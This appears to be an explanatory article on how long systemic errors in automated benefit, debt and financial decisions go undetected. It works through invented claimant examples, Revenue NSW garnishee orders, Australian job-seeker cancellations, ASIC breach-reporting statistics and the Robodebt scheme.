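# How Long Mass Errors in Automated Decisions Go Unnoticed, and Who Finds Them

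## Automated decisions and what makes an error systemic

Governments, insurers and lenders use software to decide who receives a benefit, which claims to pay, who owes a debt and who may borrow. When no person judges each case, this is called automated adjudication. It is cheap and fast. The program applies the same rule to every file, so it treats like cases alike, but it also repeats any mistake in the rule. Some of these errors have produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions, and some have lasted for years.

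### From claim to letter

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian federal agencies, defines an automated system as any computer system that automates part or all of an administrative decision. This covers both systems that decide a case and systems that recommend a decision, summarise a file for an official or fetch the facts on which an official relies.

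In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron sorts the programs by what they do with data. Rule-based systems apply written policy to the facts of a case. Data-matching systems compare databases and estimate whether two records belong to the same person. Data-mining systems search large databases for patterns, and in this field they usually produce a risk score. One decision can draw on all three types.

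Mara, an invented claimant, cleans offices part-time and applies for an income supplement. The supplement is $400 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $300 a fortnight.

1. Mara fills in an online form with her name, date of birth and address, and ticks "employed".
2. The program searches the tax authority's payroll records for the same name and date of birth. It finds a match, with pay of $1,300 a month.
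3. The rule needs a fortnightly figure. A year has 12 months and 26 fortnights, so the program converts $1,300 a month into $600 a fortnight.
4. The program applies the rule. Mara earns $300 above the threshold, so it deducts $150 and awards $250.
5. The program adds $250 to the night's payment file and drops the same number into a template letter.

In a credit application or a fraud check, a score often replaces the fourth step. A model estimates a probability, and a cut-off turns it into a yes or a no.

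Real systems work in much the same way. Revenue NSW, the tax and debt agency of the Australian state of New South Wales, can issue a garnishee order, which requires a bank to hand over money from the account of someone with unpaid fines. According to the NSW Ombudsman's *Revenue NSW* (2024), one program holds a database of people and debts, and another, a "business rule engine", works through it. The engine selects people who meet the legal conditions, such as enough time having passed since the fine, and excludes others, such as people recorded as dead. Every night the system sends certain banks a file that typically lists thousands of names. Revenue NSW issued 6,905 garnishee orders in the 2010–11 financial year and 1,517,748 in 2017–18.

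### Where a person still takes part

Revenue NSW's system was "fully automated" when it began in 2016, in the sense that nobody deliberated over or approved an order when it was issued. Staff could still intervene earlier, while entering and verifying data. A "fully automated" decision can therefore still involve people at other stages, including those who wrote the rules.

British law now has two thresholds for calling a decision automated. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) counts a decision as "solely" automated when no person plays a meaningful part in taking it. For the intelligence services, the Act uses "entirely automated", meaning that no person has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. If a clerk clicks "approve" on every case, the decisions may well be "solely" automated, but they are not "entirely" automated because the clerk could have rejected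 them. The distinction is hard to apply in practice, and the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2026), cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

In March 2019, Revenue NSW added a human check to its process, requiring an official to look at a summary report before the nightly file went out. The report used traffic lights, with one green if everyone on the list met the conditions for inclusion and another green if nobody on it met a ground for exclusion. But the rule engine had already applied those same conditions when building the list, so, as the NSW Ombudsman points out, the lights should always have been green, and they almost always were. A red light could reveal a coding error, but not a mistake in the conditions themselves.

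A person may also be the decision-maker only in law. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2025), written for people commissioning Australian federal legislation, explains that laws allowing automated decisions typically treat a nominated office-holder, such as the head of a department, as the maker of the system's decisions. The office-holder is then responsible for those decisions but may not have seen the cases.

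### Scattered mistakes and systemic error

A systemic error is a mistake in a rule, program, data source or reading of the law that makes many decisions wrong in the same way. It differs from an independent clerical mistake, such as a mistyped digit or an overlooked page.

Suppose 100 officers each decide 1,000 claims a year, and each gets 2% of them wrong. The office then makes 2,000 wrong decisions a year, give or take a hundred. If the mistakes are independent, they have little in common. One officer might misread a birth date, and another might leave out a child. A second officer who decides the same claim from scratch will usually get it right. The chance that both get it wrong is 2% of 2%, or 4 in 10,000.

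If one program replaces the officers and misreads a single rule that governs 2% of claims, it also makes 2,000 wrong decisions out of 100,000, so the overall error rate is the same. But the program wrongly decides every claim under that rule, so the errors all fall on one group of claimants. Running the program again gives the same answers, and a second AI system used as a checker may make the same mistake.

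The cause of a systemic error can be small. Suppose that, in Mara's case, the programmer converted monthly pay to fortnightly pay by halving it. Her $1,300 becomes $650 instead of $600, the deduction rises to $175, and the award falls to $225. She loses $25 a fortnight, but her letter looks entirely normal. Everyone else in her position who is paid monthly also loses money, in proportion to their pay, while people paid fortnightly lose nothing.

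An error is systemic when the wrong decisions share a cause, whether or not software is involved. A hundred officers working from the same wrong manual make a systemic error, though some will misremember or doubt the manual and so decide a few cases correctly. A program applies the mistake without that variation.

### Where systemic errors come from

Systemic errors usually start with a mistake in the code or in data matching, a misreading of the law, or a failure to update the program when the law changed.

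Programmers often change rules unintentionally when they translate them into code. Citron's example is the American food stamp programme, which limited unemployed, childless adults to three months of help. The rule had six exceptions, which referred to further exceptions. A programmer might be tempted to code only the three-month limit, and the program would then refuse everyone whom an exception protects. In Colorado, a benefits system launched in September 2004 issued hundreds of thousands of incorrect decisions, many of which Citron traces to programmers' wrong translations of hundreds of rules. The state's error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, compared with a national rate of about 5.5%. She suspects that the invalid rules might have stayed hidden if the failure had been less catastrophic. *The Automated Administrative State* attributes erroneous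 rules in benefit systems more often to mistake or inattention than to bad intent.

Data matching can go wrong by linking a file to the wrong person's record or by misinterpreting the right one. As an example of the first error, Citron cites reports that the United States' "No Fly" matching program mislabelled about 1,500 airline travellers as terrorists every week. The second error is easier to overlook. Two agencies may both hold a field called "income" or "spouse" but define it differently, which is why the Commonwealth Ombudsman advises settling such definitions early. If the payroll record in Mara's case gave income before tax, and the benefit rule counted income after tax, every matched claimant with taxable pay would get a wrong figure even though the database was accurate.

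When an agency misreads the law and writes that misreading into a program's specification, testing the program against the specification will not find the error. Revenue NSW ran its fully automated system for three years even though the law required an authorised person to decide on each order. The NSW Ombudsman's *Annexure A* (2021) records that the Ombudsman suggested the agency take legal advice on the point and later learned that it had sought none.

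A program that is correct at launch can also become wrong when parliament amends the law and nobody updates the code. This happened in the Australian job-seeker cancellations that the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) examined. One precaution in the Ombudsman's guide is to record beside each coded rule the section of the Act it comes from, so that somebody can find the rule when the section changes. This works only if people wrote the rules down. A paper co-written by the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho mentions an American state agency that claimed its AI system had taught itself all of the state's eligibility rules. It is unclear what one would check against the statute in such a system.

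### Three cases that strain the definition

Some systems do great harm while working as designed. Before August 2016, Revenue NSW's orders could take everything in a person's account. Many people who complained did not dispute the fine or the debt. They had found out at the cash register that they could not pay for groceries, or could not buy a ticket home. Leaving aside for now who had authorised the orders, taking the whole balance was a harsh rule correctly applied, so it was not a systemic error under the definition above.

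The objection is that "as designed" assumes somebody designed it. The NSW Ombudsman found no mention of the garnishee power in the minister's speech introducing the bill or the debate that followed, and when the state's courts made such orders against wages, they had to leave the debtor a minimum. Perhaps parliament would have called the result a mistake. Still, if harshness alone counts as error, every disagreement about policy becomes an error, and no fact an investigator could establish would settle it. The narrower definition seems preferable, although it excludes some serious harm. It does cover some of what happened in the same accounts, because federal law protects certain recent social security payments from garnishee orders. Taking those payments is an error whatever one thinks of the policy.

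A risk score that flags one group more often is harder to classify. Suppose groups A and B each have 10,000 claimants, of whom 400 in A and 200 in B are overclaiming. A score flags 800 people in A and 400 in B, and catches every overclaimer. A flag is right half the time in both groups. But the score also flags 400 of the 9,600 honest people in A, about 4.2%, and 200 of the 9,800 in B, about 2.0%, so an honest person in A is about twice as likely to face an investigation. Whether this counts as an error depends on whether fairness requires flags to be equally reliable in both groups or honest people to be equally likely to be flagged, and more accurate arithmetic can't settle that.

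Unequal rates therefore establish a systemic error only when an identifiable mistake lies behind them. If investigators had looked harder at group A for years, the figure of 400 would partly reflect that extra scrutiny, and a model trained on it would reproduce the bias. A high accuracy score can hide such a flaw. Revenue NSW built a model to identify vulnerable people and spare them garnishee orders, and trained it on 60,000 people whom staff had earlier judged eligible for refunds. The agency reported 96% accuracy, measured against what its staff would have decided. If the staff had overlooked some kind of hardship, the model could miss it too and still score well.

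Governments tend to separate doubts about a system's effectiveness from concerns such as privacy and fairness. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) covers 61 automated systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled. Doubts about effectiveness contributed to 31 of these decisions, and official concern about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination contributed to 13. A system could be counted in both groups.

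The garnishee orders are also an example of an unlawful process reaching a lawful outcome. State law let the commissioner for fines, or someone the commissioner authorised, make an order only if "satisfied" that enforcement was permitted. Between January 2016 and March 2019 nobody with that authority decided whether this was so, and the Ombudsman found the system contrary to law throughout. Yet presumably most of the debtors owed the money and an official who had read the files would have signed most of the orders.

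Lawyers disagreed about the later versions, in which an official approved a whole list based on green lights. The Ombudsman's counsel doubted that the official was really exercising discretion, which they thought included choosing between a garnishee order, seizure of property and a charge on land. The state's Solicitor General saw no duty to weigh those alternatives in each case, partly because there were so many decisions. The Ombudsman accepted the Solicitor General's opinion overall but warned that this argument could become circular, since the technology had produced the high volume. Both sides agreed that an official may make decisions in batches but may not simply rubber-stamp them.

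The 2016–2019 orders are best counted as a systemic error, because one misreading of the law left all of them without valid authority. A debtor who owed $300 and lost $300 has arguably suffered no wrong result, which matters when a government works out compensation but matters less for how errors come to light. No debtor could have seen the defect from a bank statement, and when the complaints began, neither the complainants nor the Ombudsman knew that a machine was issuing the orders.

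### Why an appeal leaves the rule in place

Suppose Mara does notice and appeals. An official works out her fortnightly income by hand and replaces $225 with $250. The appeal has succeeded, but the line of code that halves monthly pay is still there, and that night it runs on everyone else's claim. Unless the official has locked the corrected figure, the code may run on Mara's claim again when her next payslip arrives.

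In an appeal, the reviewer decides whether one claimant received the right decision, and the remedy is a new decision for that claimant. Statutory safeguards for automated decisions are also limited to the individual case. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* gives people the right to receive information about a decision taken about them, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. None of these rights obliges the organisation to check other people's decisions for the same error.

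An appeal could still expose the rule if someone at the hearing recognised it, but the claimant is badly placed to do so. In Colorado, even after years of repairs, people could not readily tell whether a wrong decision came from a mistranslated rule or from a mistaken fact about them. Citron adds that hearing officers tend to presume the computer is right, and that the cost of proving it wrong falls on the individual case. American courts decide how much procedure a person is due by weighing its cost against its benefit. Working out a program's logic is expensive, and the benefit is spread over everyone the program misjudges. Mara's error costs her $650 a year, which would not pay for an expert witness. If 20,000 claimants each lose that amount, their combined loss is $13 million a year, but each hearing is about only one claimant's loss.

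In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that welfare recipients were entitled to a hearing before they lost their benefits. Soon afterward, Jerry Mashaw, a legal scholar at Yale, argued that fair hearings would not be enough to ensure accurate decisions and urged agencies to build quality assurance systems as well, according to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025).

An agency can help affected individuals for a long time without changing the system, whether or not the underlying rule counts as an error. When many people with emptied accounts began contacting Revenue NSW, the agency let each of them claim back $100 for basic expenses such as food. By mid-2014 the NSW Ombudsman had suggested leaving a minimum balance in every account instead. Revenue NSW made that change in August 2016.

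## Detection lag and how it is measured

Measuring a delay like Revenue NSW's means subtracting one date from another, and the difficulty lies in choosing the dates.

### Six dates

Suppose the program that halved Mara's pay went live on 1 March 2020 and made its first wrong decision that night. That decision is the onset of the error. In June 2021 an official corrected Mara's award on appeal and noted in her file that the system had halved her monthly pay, but nobody looked at the note again. The note is the first signal, meaning the earliest complaint, ruling, memo or anomaly within the organisation's reach from which somebody could have recognised the error.

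In February 2023 an analyst notices that people with monthly pay get slightly too little. She finds the line of code responsible, and her manager accepts that it affects all of them (recognition). A programmer corrects the line in May 2023, and the wrong decisions stop. The agency publishes a notice in September 2023 (public disclosure) and pays the arrears in 2024 (redress).

Detection lag is the time from when the error began to when someone recognized it, which here was 35 months. Response lag is the time from recognition to when the wrong decisions stopped, which was three months. In total, the program made wrong decisions for 38 months.

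In the 15 months before the first signal, the agency had little chance of knowing about the error. It then had the evidence in a file for 20 months and did not use it. Better monitoring might have shortened the first part of this detection lag, but shortening the second would have required someone to read appeal files for signs of problems with the program.

Neither lag includes disclosure or redress, though both matter a great deal to claimants, who cannot ask for arrears they have never heard of. Disclosure is often the easiest date for an outsider to find, but it is a poor substitute for the date of recognition. Dating the discovery of Mara's error from the public notice would give a detection lag of 42 months instead of 35 and would miss the response lag.

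The dates need not fall in this order. A newspaper may disclose an error before the agency acknowledges it. An agency may replace a program for unrelated reasons and so stop an error that nobody ever recognises. A warning can also come before the onset, as happened in Australia.

### When "must" became "may"

Australian job seekers must meet "mutual obligations", such as attending appointments and applying for jobs, in return for income support. The Targeted Compliance Framework, in force since July 2018, sets the penalties for people who do not. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy, and Services Australia pays and cancels the benefits.

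People who miss obligations collect demerits, and after five they may enter a "penalty zone". In that zone, the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs one week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. After a third, the person loses the payment, waits four weeks and has to apply again. An official at Services Australia decides whether the excuse was reasonable. If the official records that it was not, the computer cancels the payment.

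This matched the law until 8 April 2022. Before then, the Social Security (Administration) Act said that the head of the department "must" impose the penalty. An amendment changed "must" to "may", so officials also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate in the person's circumstances, for example if someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that neither agency changed its procedures or the program, and that officials continued to judge the excuse in each case without considering whether cancellation was appropriate.

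Services Australia had asked about the key change, the removal of "must", a year earlier. In April 2021 DEWR sent it a draft of the bill and described the change as adding flexibility. Services Australia asked for more detail and called a discussion "critically important". The agencies met on 27 April, and DEWR then wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes, not to change them. Services Australia raised no further concerns. It could not show the Ombudsman any record that it had worked out how the new discretion would fit with automatic cancellation.

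Policy staff at DEWR thought the lawyers understood how the automation worked, while the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording implied.

The question asked in April 2021 should probably count as a first signal, because an honest answer would have exposed the mismatch and the people asking ran the payments. This is debatable, since the question concerned a draft and no wrong decision had yet been made.

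After the law changed, neither agency's checks caught the error. DEWR tested new releases of its software against its own business rules. Services Australia had a system for checking whether legislation supported decisions, but both agencies already believed that it supported the automatic cancellations, and the Ombudsman thought these checks were unlikely to have found the problem. The amending Act also required the head of DEWR to set out digital protections. DEWR deferred them after a royal commission reported on Robodebt, an unlawful debt-recovery scheme, and they still did not exist in August 2025.

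In September 2023, outside lawyers advising DEWR on a separate issue pointed out the error. DEWR took almost six weeks to formally ask for advice, and received a draft in March 2024. It paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024 without announcing the pause. By then 964 people had lost their payments.

DEWR briefed the Ombudsman's office on 27 November 2024. The next day, in a note published with its quarterly data, it said that it had discovered the problem in July 2024 and "immediately stopped the cancellation of these payments". But according to the Ombudsman's chronology, DEWR was aware of potentially unlawful cancellations in September 2023. The Ombudsman called the delay of almost ten months that followed unacceptable.

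The choice of date leaves the total unchanged at 27 months but moves the blame around:

| Day taken as recognition | Detection lag | Response lag |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023: outside lawyers raise the problem | 17 months | 10 months |
| March 2024: DEWR receives draft legal advice | 23 months | 4 months |
| July 2024: the date in DEWR's public note | 27 months | none |

September 2023 is a better date for recognition than March 2024, because the lawyers had by then identified a defect in every cancellation under the rule. The months spent confirming it count as part of the response. The case for March 2024 is that the Ombudsman was not sure DEWR should have paused the cancellations on the lawyers' first warning, but had no doubt that the draft advice gave DEWR enough to act on. If the cancellations came at an even rate, about a third of the 964 people lost their payments after September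 2023, and more than 100 of them after the draft advice.

The stop date also depends on which decisions are counted. After the July pause, another 45 people automatically lost payments under a different section of the Act, which covers job seekers who do not re-establish contact within four weeks. DEWR paused those cancellations on 24 September 2024. Reductions of one or two weeks' payment, which the amendment had also made discretionary, continued until 6 March 2025, although the Ombudsman's finding of unlawfulness covers only the cancellations. In mid-2025 DEWR was still reviewing the 964 decisions one by one and paying compensation, so somebody who lost a payment in April 2022 could have waited more than three years.

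Other errors in the same program show that slow detection and slow correction do not always go together. In April 2020 DEWR's IT staff found that the program had been keeping some people in the penalty zone too long since July 2018. Detection took 21 months, and the fix took more than two years after that. Another error, which put 88 people in the penalty zone before they had completed an assessment, also dated from July 2018. DEWR found it only in May 2024, after almost six years, and fixed it by the end of June. A single figure for how long each error lasted would not separate the time before DEWR knew about it from the time DEWR then took to fix it.

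### 715 breaches at 12 financial groups

A handful of public scandals cannot show how long detection lags usually are, but Australian financial firms must report significant breaches of the law to their regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC). ASIC's *Review of selected financial services groups’ compliance with the breach reporting obligation* (2018) covers the 715 breaches that the four largest banks and eight smaller groups reported between 2014 and 2017. For each breach, ASIC asked when it first occurred, when the firm identified it, when an investigation began and when the firm reported it.

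The firms took a mean of 1,517 days (a little over four years) and a median of 925 days (about two and a half years) to identify a breach after it first occurred. An investigation began a mean of 28 days later, and the report reached ASIC a mean of 128 days after that. At least half of the investigations began on or before the day of identification. Based on the means, about nine-tenths of the time between a breach first occurring and ASIC receiving the report passed before anyone at the firm identified the breach.

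Detection times varied widely. Of the 686 breaches that firms could date, they identified 200 within a year of the first occurrence, including 12 that they anticipated, but 256 went unidentified for more than four years. The four big banks took longer (a mean of 1,726 days) than the smaller groups (995). ASIC observed that old and varied computer systems make errors harder to find, which may partly explain the difference.

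For the remaining 29 breaches, the firms could not say when the breaches had started. One firm had charged wrong fees on credit and debit cards. It had data for only the past seven years, so it limited refunds to that period, in which it had overcharged customers by about $7 million. Missing start dates can limit refunds in this way, but they have little effect on the overall mean, which would rise only to about 1,600 days if all 29 breaches had begun ten years before identification.

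ASIC's "identification" comes earlier than recognition in the sense used for Mara. It occurs when a firm identifies an incident that later turns out to be a significant breach, and the firm may not yet know that the problem is systemic. One firm failed to honour quotes that it had promised to keep valid for a fixed period. It noticed an instance almost a year and a half after the first one, then took two more years to log it as a breach and begin an investigation. It reported to ASIC four months later, having taken effective steps to stop the error only shortly before. Because recognition arguably took almost three and a half years, two years longer than identification, the 1,517 days understate the detection lag for breaches like this one.

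The law at the time gave firms little reason to recognise a breach early. They had to report a significant breach within ten business days of becoming aware of it. A senior barrister advised ASIC in 2015 that the ten days began only when the responsible officer knew, rather than suspected, both that there was a breach and that it was significant. A longer investigation therefore postponed the deadline. Even so, firms missed it in 110 cases, 84 of them at one bank, NAB.

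The firms also told ASIC how each breach had come to light, and some named more than one channel:

| Channel | Breaches | Share of 715 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of the business unit concerned | 331 | 46% |
| Internal audit or compliance departments | 164 | 23% |
| Customer complaints | 67 | 9% |
| Contact with ASIC | 15 | 2% |
| Other | 183 | 26% |

Firms seem to have found many errors when they happened to be reviewing or updating their processes, systems or documents. One firm missed such an opportunity in 2014, when it moved the handling of disputed card transactions to a new unit that did not review the existing controls. A review would have revealed that the firm was failing to refund fees and interest properly in a fifth of cases. The firm investigated in 2016 and 2017, and thought the error probably went back to 2007.

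Only one of the 715 breaches came from a whistleblower. ASIC said a markedly higher number would have worried it, because staff who can raise concerns internally don't need to go around their managers. That is a fair reading, but the number could also be low because staff kept quiet. In a survey by one of the groups, only 53% of staff said they felt comfortable speaking out about risks in 2015, and 70% in 2016. Staff identified 331 breaches but received formal recognition or a reward for only nine of them.

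Firms usually reacted quickly to the complaints that led them to a breach. In 58 of the 67 cases they began to investigate after nine complaints or fewer, and mostly after one or two. In the other nine they began only after ten or more, and in three of those after more than 100. Over eight years, one firm made errors in opening accounts that kept more than 100,000 customers from getting the full benefits of their accounts. Complaints began four years before the firm reported the breach. Its first investigation found only part of the cause, and complaints continued, passing 120 before a second investigation led to a report. These counts cover only breaches that firms found through complaints. If customers complained but the firm learned nothing from it, the breach is recorded under another channel or not at all.

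Most of this data does not concern automated decisions. The firms named a deficiency in their computer systems as a cause of 257 breaches, or 36%. They blamed deficient processes for 65% and staff who ignored policy for 21%; again, some breaches had more than one cause. One breach was a financial adviser's misconduct over six years of employment. In another, a firm's system failed to cancel direct debits on about 2,000 accounts and took about $3 million in fees that customers did not owe. Of the two, only the direct debit failure resembles Mara's case. The 715 breaches also include repeats, because a breach that affected several licensed companies in one group counts once for each company, and 512 were distinct. The four-year average is therefore a guide to how slowly large financial organisations found their own serious mistakes of every kind, but only a loose guide to automated adjudication.

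Longer breaches cost each customer more on average. ASIC compared 134 breaches that caused customers losses and lasted up to four years with 134 that lasted longer. Each set affected about 2.2 million customers, but the average loss per customer was $74 in the shorter breaches and $139 in the longer ones. Where customers had lost money, the first compensation payment came an average of 2,145 days, or nearly six years, after the breach first occurred.

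### Why later averages are so much lower

ASIC's *Insights from the reportable situations regime* (2024), which covers July 2023 to June 2024, reports that firms took a mean of 415 days and a median of 73 from first occurrence to the start of an investigation. Only 23% of reports involved a delay of more than a year. This seems a large improvement on the earlier review, in which the mean was more than 1,500 days.

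Much of it may be due to a change in the reporting rules in October 2021. Before then, firms reported only the breaches they judged to be significant. The law now treats some breaches as significant in every case, so firms have to report them automatically, as the law firm Mallesons explains in *Living with the new ASIC breach regime*. The duty to report now also covers lenders and mortgage brokers with a credit licence. The 12 groups had filed 715 reports in four years, while 1,024 licensed firms filed 12,298 in the year to June 2024.

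The new reports are mostly about minor errors. In 45% of them, only one customer was affected, and 60% listed staff negligence or error as a root cause, compared with 7% that listed a system deficiency. A clerk who gives one customer wrong information makes an independent mistake, which a colleague or the customer can spot within weeks. Thousands of these reports lower the average detection lag without any systemic error being found sooner.

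ASIC also broke the delays down by the number of customers affected, which is more useful here:

| Customers affected | Median days to start of investigation | Mean days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 225 |
| 2–9 | 90.5 | 362 |
| 10–99 | 177 | 706 |
| 100–999 | 328 | 1,018 |
| 1,000–99,999 | 470 | 1,241 |
| 100,000 or more | 873 | 1,967 |

For the largest breaches, the mean delay was well over five years, longer than the mean for all breaches in the 2018 review. The exact figure is not very reliable, because this group had few cases, about 0.3% of the reports, and its median had risen by 346 days since the year before. The pattern across the table is steadier. However, an error that runs for longer has time to reach more people, so the delay is partly a cause of the size, and the pattern does not show that big errors are harder to see. ASIC sensibly concluded that firms should find breaches earlier.

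A smaller rule change during the same year shows how easily the average delay can change. In October 2023 ASIC stopped requiring reports of certain misleading statements, many of which had affected only one customer and caused no financial loss. The number of reports fell by 27% from the previous year, and the median delay rose from 62 days in the first quarter of the reporting year to 93.5 days in the last. After adjusting for the change in the mix of reports, ASIC found that delays were broadly similar to the previous year's.

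The sources of detection had changed less. Staff or business units accounted for 48% of the reports, internal compliance for 16%, complaints to the firm for 15% and ASIC for 0.6%. Where customers had lost money, however, complaints to the firm or to an outside dispute body accounted for 28% of the reports.

The counts have since been almost flat. ASIC's *Reportable situations data dashboard* (2026) records 12,001 reports for the year to June 2025 and 11,838 for the year to June 2026, but who reports and what they report have again changed. Since late June 2025, firms have not had to report certain breaches if they fixed them within 60 days, no more than ten consumers were affected and the total loss was at most $1,000. The exemption removes quick discoveries from the data, so it should raise the average delay even if no firm becomes slower. The number of small licensees (those with revenue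 under $50 million) filing at least one report rose from 648 to 935 between the two years.

The dashboard also omits 136 reports from the year to June 2025, which ASIC excluded because readers could have identified them individually. The breaches in those reports affected 5.4 million customers. Delays tend to be longer for breaches that affect more people, so the exclusion may make the published delays look shorter. Firms supply all the dates, and ASIC does not verify them.

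The later data do not establish that Australian firms find systemic errors faster than they did in 2017, and some evidence suggests that they do not. *ASIC steps up breach reporting focus with even deeper insights*, a trade press article from ifa, reports that ASIC reviewed firms under the new regime and still found weaknesses in how they identified, escalated and recorded incidents.

### The errors nobody has found

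Even with better reporting rules, a lag can enter the data only after somebody has found the error, so errors with long lags are the most likely to be missing.

If every systemic error has the same chance of discovery each month, however long it has already lasted, lags follow an exponential distribution. The share of errors found within *t* years is then 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the mean lag in years and e is about 2.718. For example, suppose the true mean is six years, equivalent to about a 15% chance of discovery a year, and 1,000 errors all began four years ago.

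After four years, a share of 1 − e^(−4/6), or about 49%, has been found, which is 487 of the 1,000 errors. None of these can have a lag of more than four years, and their mean lag is 1.8 years. The other 513 are still running. Since the chance of discovery does not depend on an error's age, they will take another six years on average, or ten in all. The mean lag across both groups is therefore six years, but a researcher who collects the known cases today sees only the 487 and would conclude that organisations usually find their errors in less than two years.

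If the exponential assumption holds, the researcher could in principle work backwards from the observed mean lag to the true mean lag, but the estimate is very unstable. Even if the true mean were enormous, the errors found within four years would have a mean lag of at most two years, since their discoveries would be spread evenly over the period. All true means from six years upwards therefore produce observed means between 1.8 and 2.0 years. An observed mean of 1.9 years would imply a true mean of about 13 years, but a few weeks' uncertainty about when the errors began could double that estimate.

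The detection lags ASIC found in 2018 roughly fit an exponential distribution, in which the standard deviation equals the mean. Their mean was 1,517 days and their standard deviation was 1,590. With that mean, 38% of lags should exceed four years, and 37% did. The fit is worse for early discoveries, where 21% of errors should have been found within the first year but 29% were. Because this comparison covers only errors that somebody found, it cannot show that undiscovered errors follow the same curve.

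ASIC selected breaches by the date firms reported them rather than the date they began, which reduces the bias. A breach from 2003 and a breach from 2015 could both enter the data if firms reported them in 2016. If new errors had always begun at a constant rate and all of them eventually came to light, the breaches reported in any year would have the correct average lag. Neither condition is likely to hold for automated decisions. New errors probably become more frequent as organisations automate more of their work, and recent errors can be in the data only if their lags are short. If the number of new errors grew by 10% a year and the true mean lag was six years, the errors found in a given year would have a mean lag of about 3.8 years. Some errors never come to light because the organisation replaces the program or deletes the old records first.

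Errors also don't all have an equal chance of being found, and this makes the bias worse. A cancelled payment is hard to miss, but a payment that is $25 short, like Mara's, is a silent error, one that its victims cannot see from what they receive. If half of all errors are visible and have a mean lag of one year, and the other half are silent and have a mean lag of 11 years, the overall mean is still six. After four years, people will have found 98% of the visible errors and about 30% of the silent ones, so visible errors will make up roughly three-quarters of the known cases although they are only half of the total. If customers tend to find visible errors and auditors tend to find silent ones, a table of discovery channels drawn from the known cases will also overstate the customers' share.

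## Wrongful debts and fraud findings

Wrongful demands for money can continue for years, even though the people who receive them can see the amount and often know that it is wrong. An Australian program raised false debts for more than four years, a program in Michigan made false findings of fraud for almost two, and the Dutch tax administration spent about ten years reclaiming whole years of childcare support over minor faults. Officials in the Australian and Dutch governments had legal advice against these practices before either took hold.

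### Robodebt: one year's pay, 26 fortnights

The Australian Department of Human Services (DHS) developed Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments from people who had received benefits as far back as 2010–11. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging", which was neither accurate nor lawful.

Tom, another invented claimant, is entitled to the same supplement as Mara, $400 a fortnight less 50 cents for every dollar he earns above $300. He has no work for the first 13 fortnights of the year, truthfully reports no earnings, and receives $5,200. He then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. His tax record shows only his total for the year, $26,000. The program divides this by 26 and treats him as having earned $1,000 in every fortnight.

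| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | $0 | $2,000 |
| Pay after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Supplement received | $400 | none claimed |
| Supplement due on averaged pay | $50 | none claimed |

On these figures, Tom received $350 too much in each of 13 fortnights, and the program bills him for $4,550. He owes nothing. The program wrongly assigned half of his wages to the months when he was out of work.

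Averaging works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. For others it can produce a false debt, as it did for Tom, or miss a real one. A claimant who earned $600 every second fortnight and nothing in between, and hid all of it, would owe $150 for each fortnight with income. But his average is $300, exactly at the threshold, so the program would find no debt.

Terry Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, explains why Robodebt was unlawful as well as inaccurate. DHS averaged people's income when it needed their actual income for each fortnight, so it had no real evidence that a debt existed. It also left people to prove that they owed nothing. Since the scheme reached back to 2010–11, somebody who got a letter in 2016 might have needed payslips more than five years old. The relevant departments already held data showing that many claimants'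 incomes varied.

According to Carney, the scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. The government had to repay or write off $1.751 billion, or about $3,300 a person. A further settlement in 2025 brought the total cost to $2.4 billion.

### Who warned the Australian government

Officials were warned about the scheme before it began. In June 2014 DHS set out its main features in a minute that did not identify the law as an obstacle, according to the legal magazine LSJ. DHS told the Department of Social Services (DSS) about the idea in October, but DHS managers had decided to develop the proposal alone. DSS sought legal advice anyway, and learned in November that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to DHS at the time. In 2015 the Minister for Social Services, whose department had received the advice,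 put the scheme forward as a budget measure.

The people who received the letters could tell something was wrong, but they had trouble getting anyone to listen. Context's *Australian Robodebt scandal shows the risk of rule by algorithm* describes two of them. Nathan Kearney, a musician, got a demand in 2016 and could not reach a person in government to dispute it. Debt collectors phoned him, the government withheld his tax refund, and a year later a second letter put the debt at about $4,000, roughly twice the first figure. Melanie Klieve, a spa supervisor, did get through, but when she said she could not live on what remained of her benefit after the deductions, the person on the phone told her nothing could be done.

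APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's prudential regulator, records that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that claimants also won many first-tier cases in which members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected income averaging. But each decision settled only one person's debt, and DHS kept using averaging. Several inquiries by oversight bodies did not stop it either.

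In March 2019 the government received legal advice that the scheme was probably unlawful, according to Context, but it kept the scheme going for another eight months. In November it announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaging. On 27 November the Federal Court made its order in *Amato v Commonwealth*, in which Justice Davies treated a debt decision of this kind as legally "irrational" because no probative evidence supported it.

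Scott Morrison, the prime minister at the time, apologised in parliament in 2020 for any hurt or harm, but defended the "difficult job" of recovering welfare debts. The Prime Minister of Australia's later statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, accuses ministers of dismissing or ignoring concerns from victims, public servants, community organisations and legal experts for almost five years. The statement came from the Labor government that followed and concerned its political opponents, and Labor had made the inquiry an election promise.

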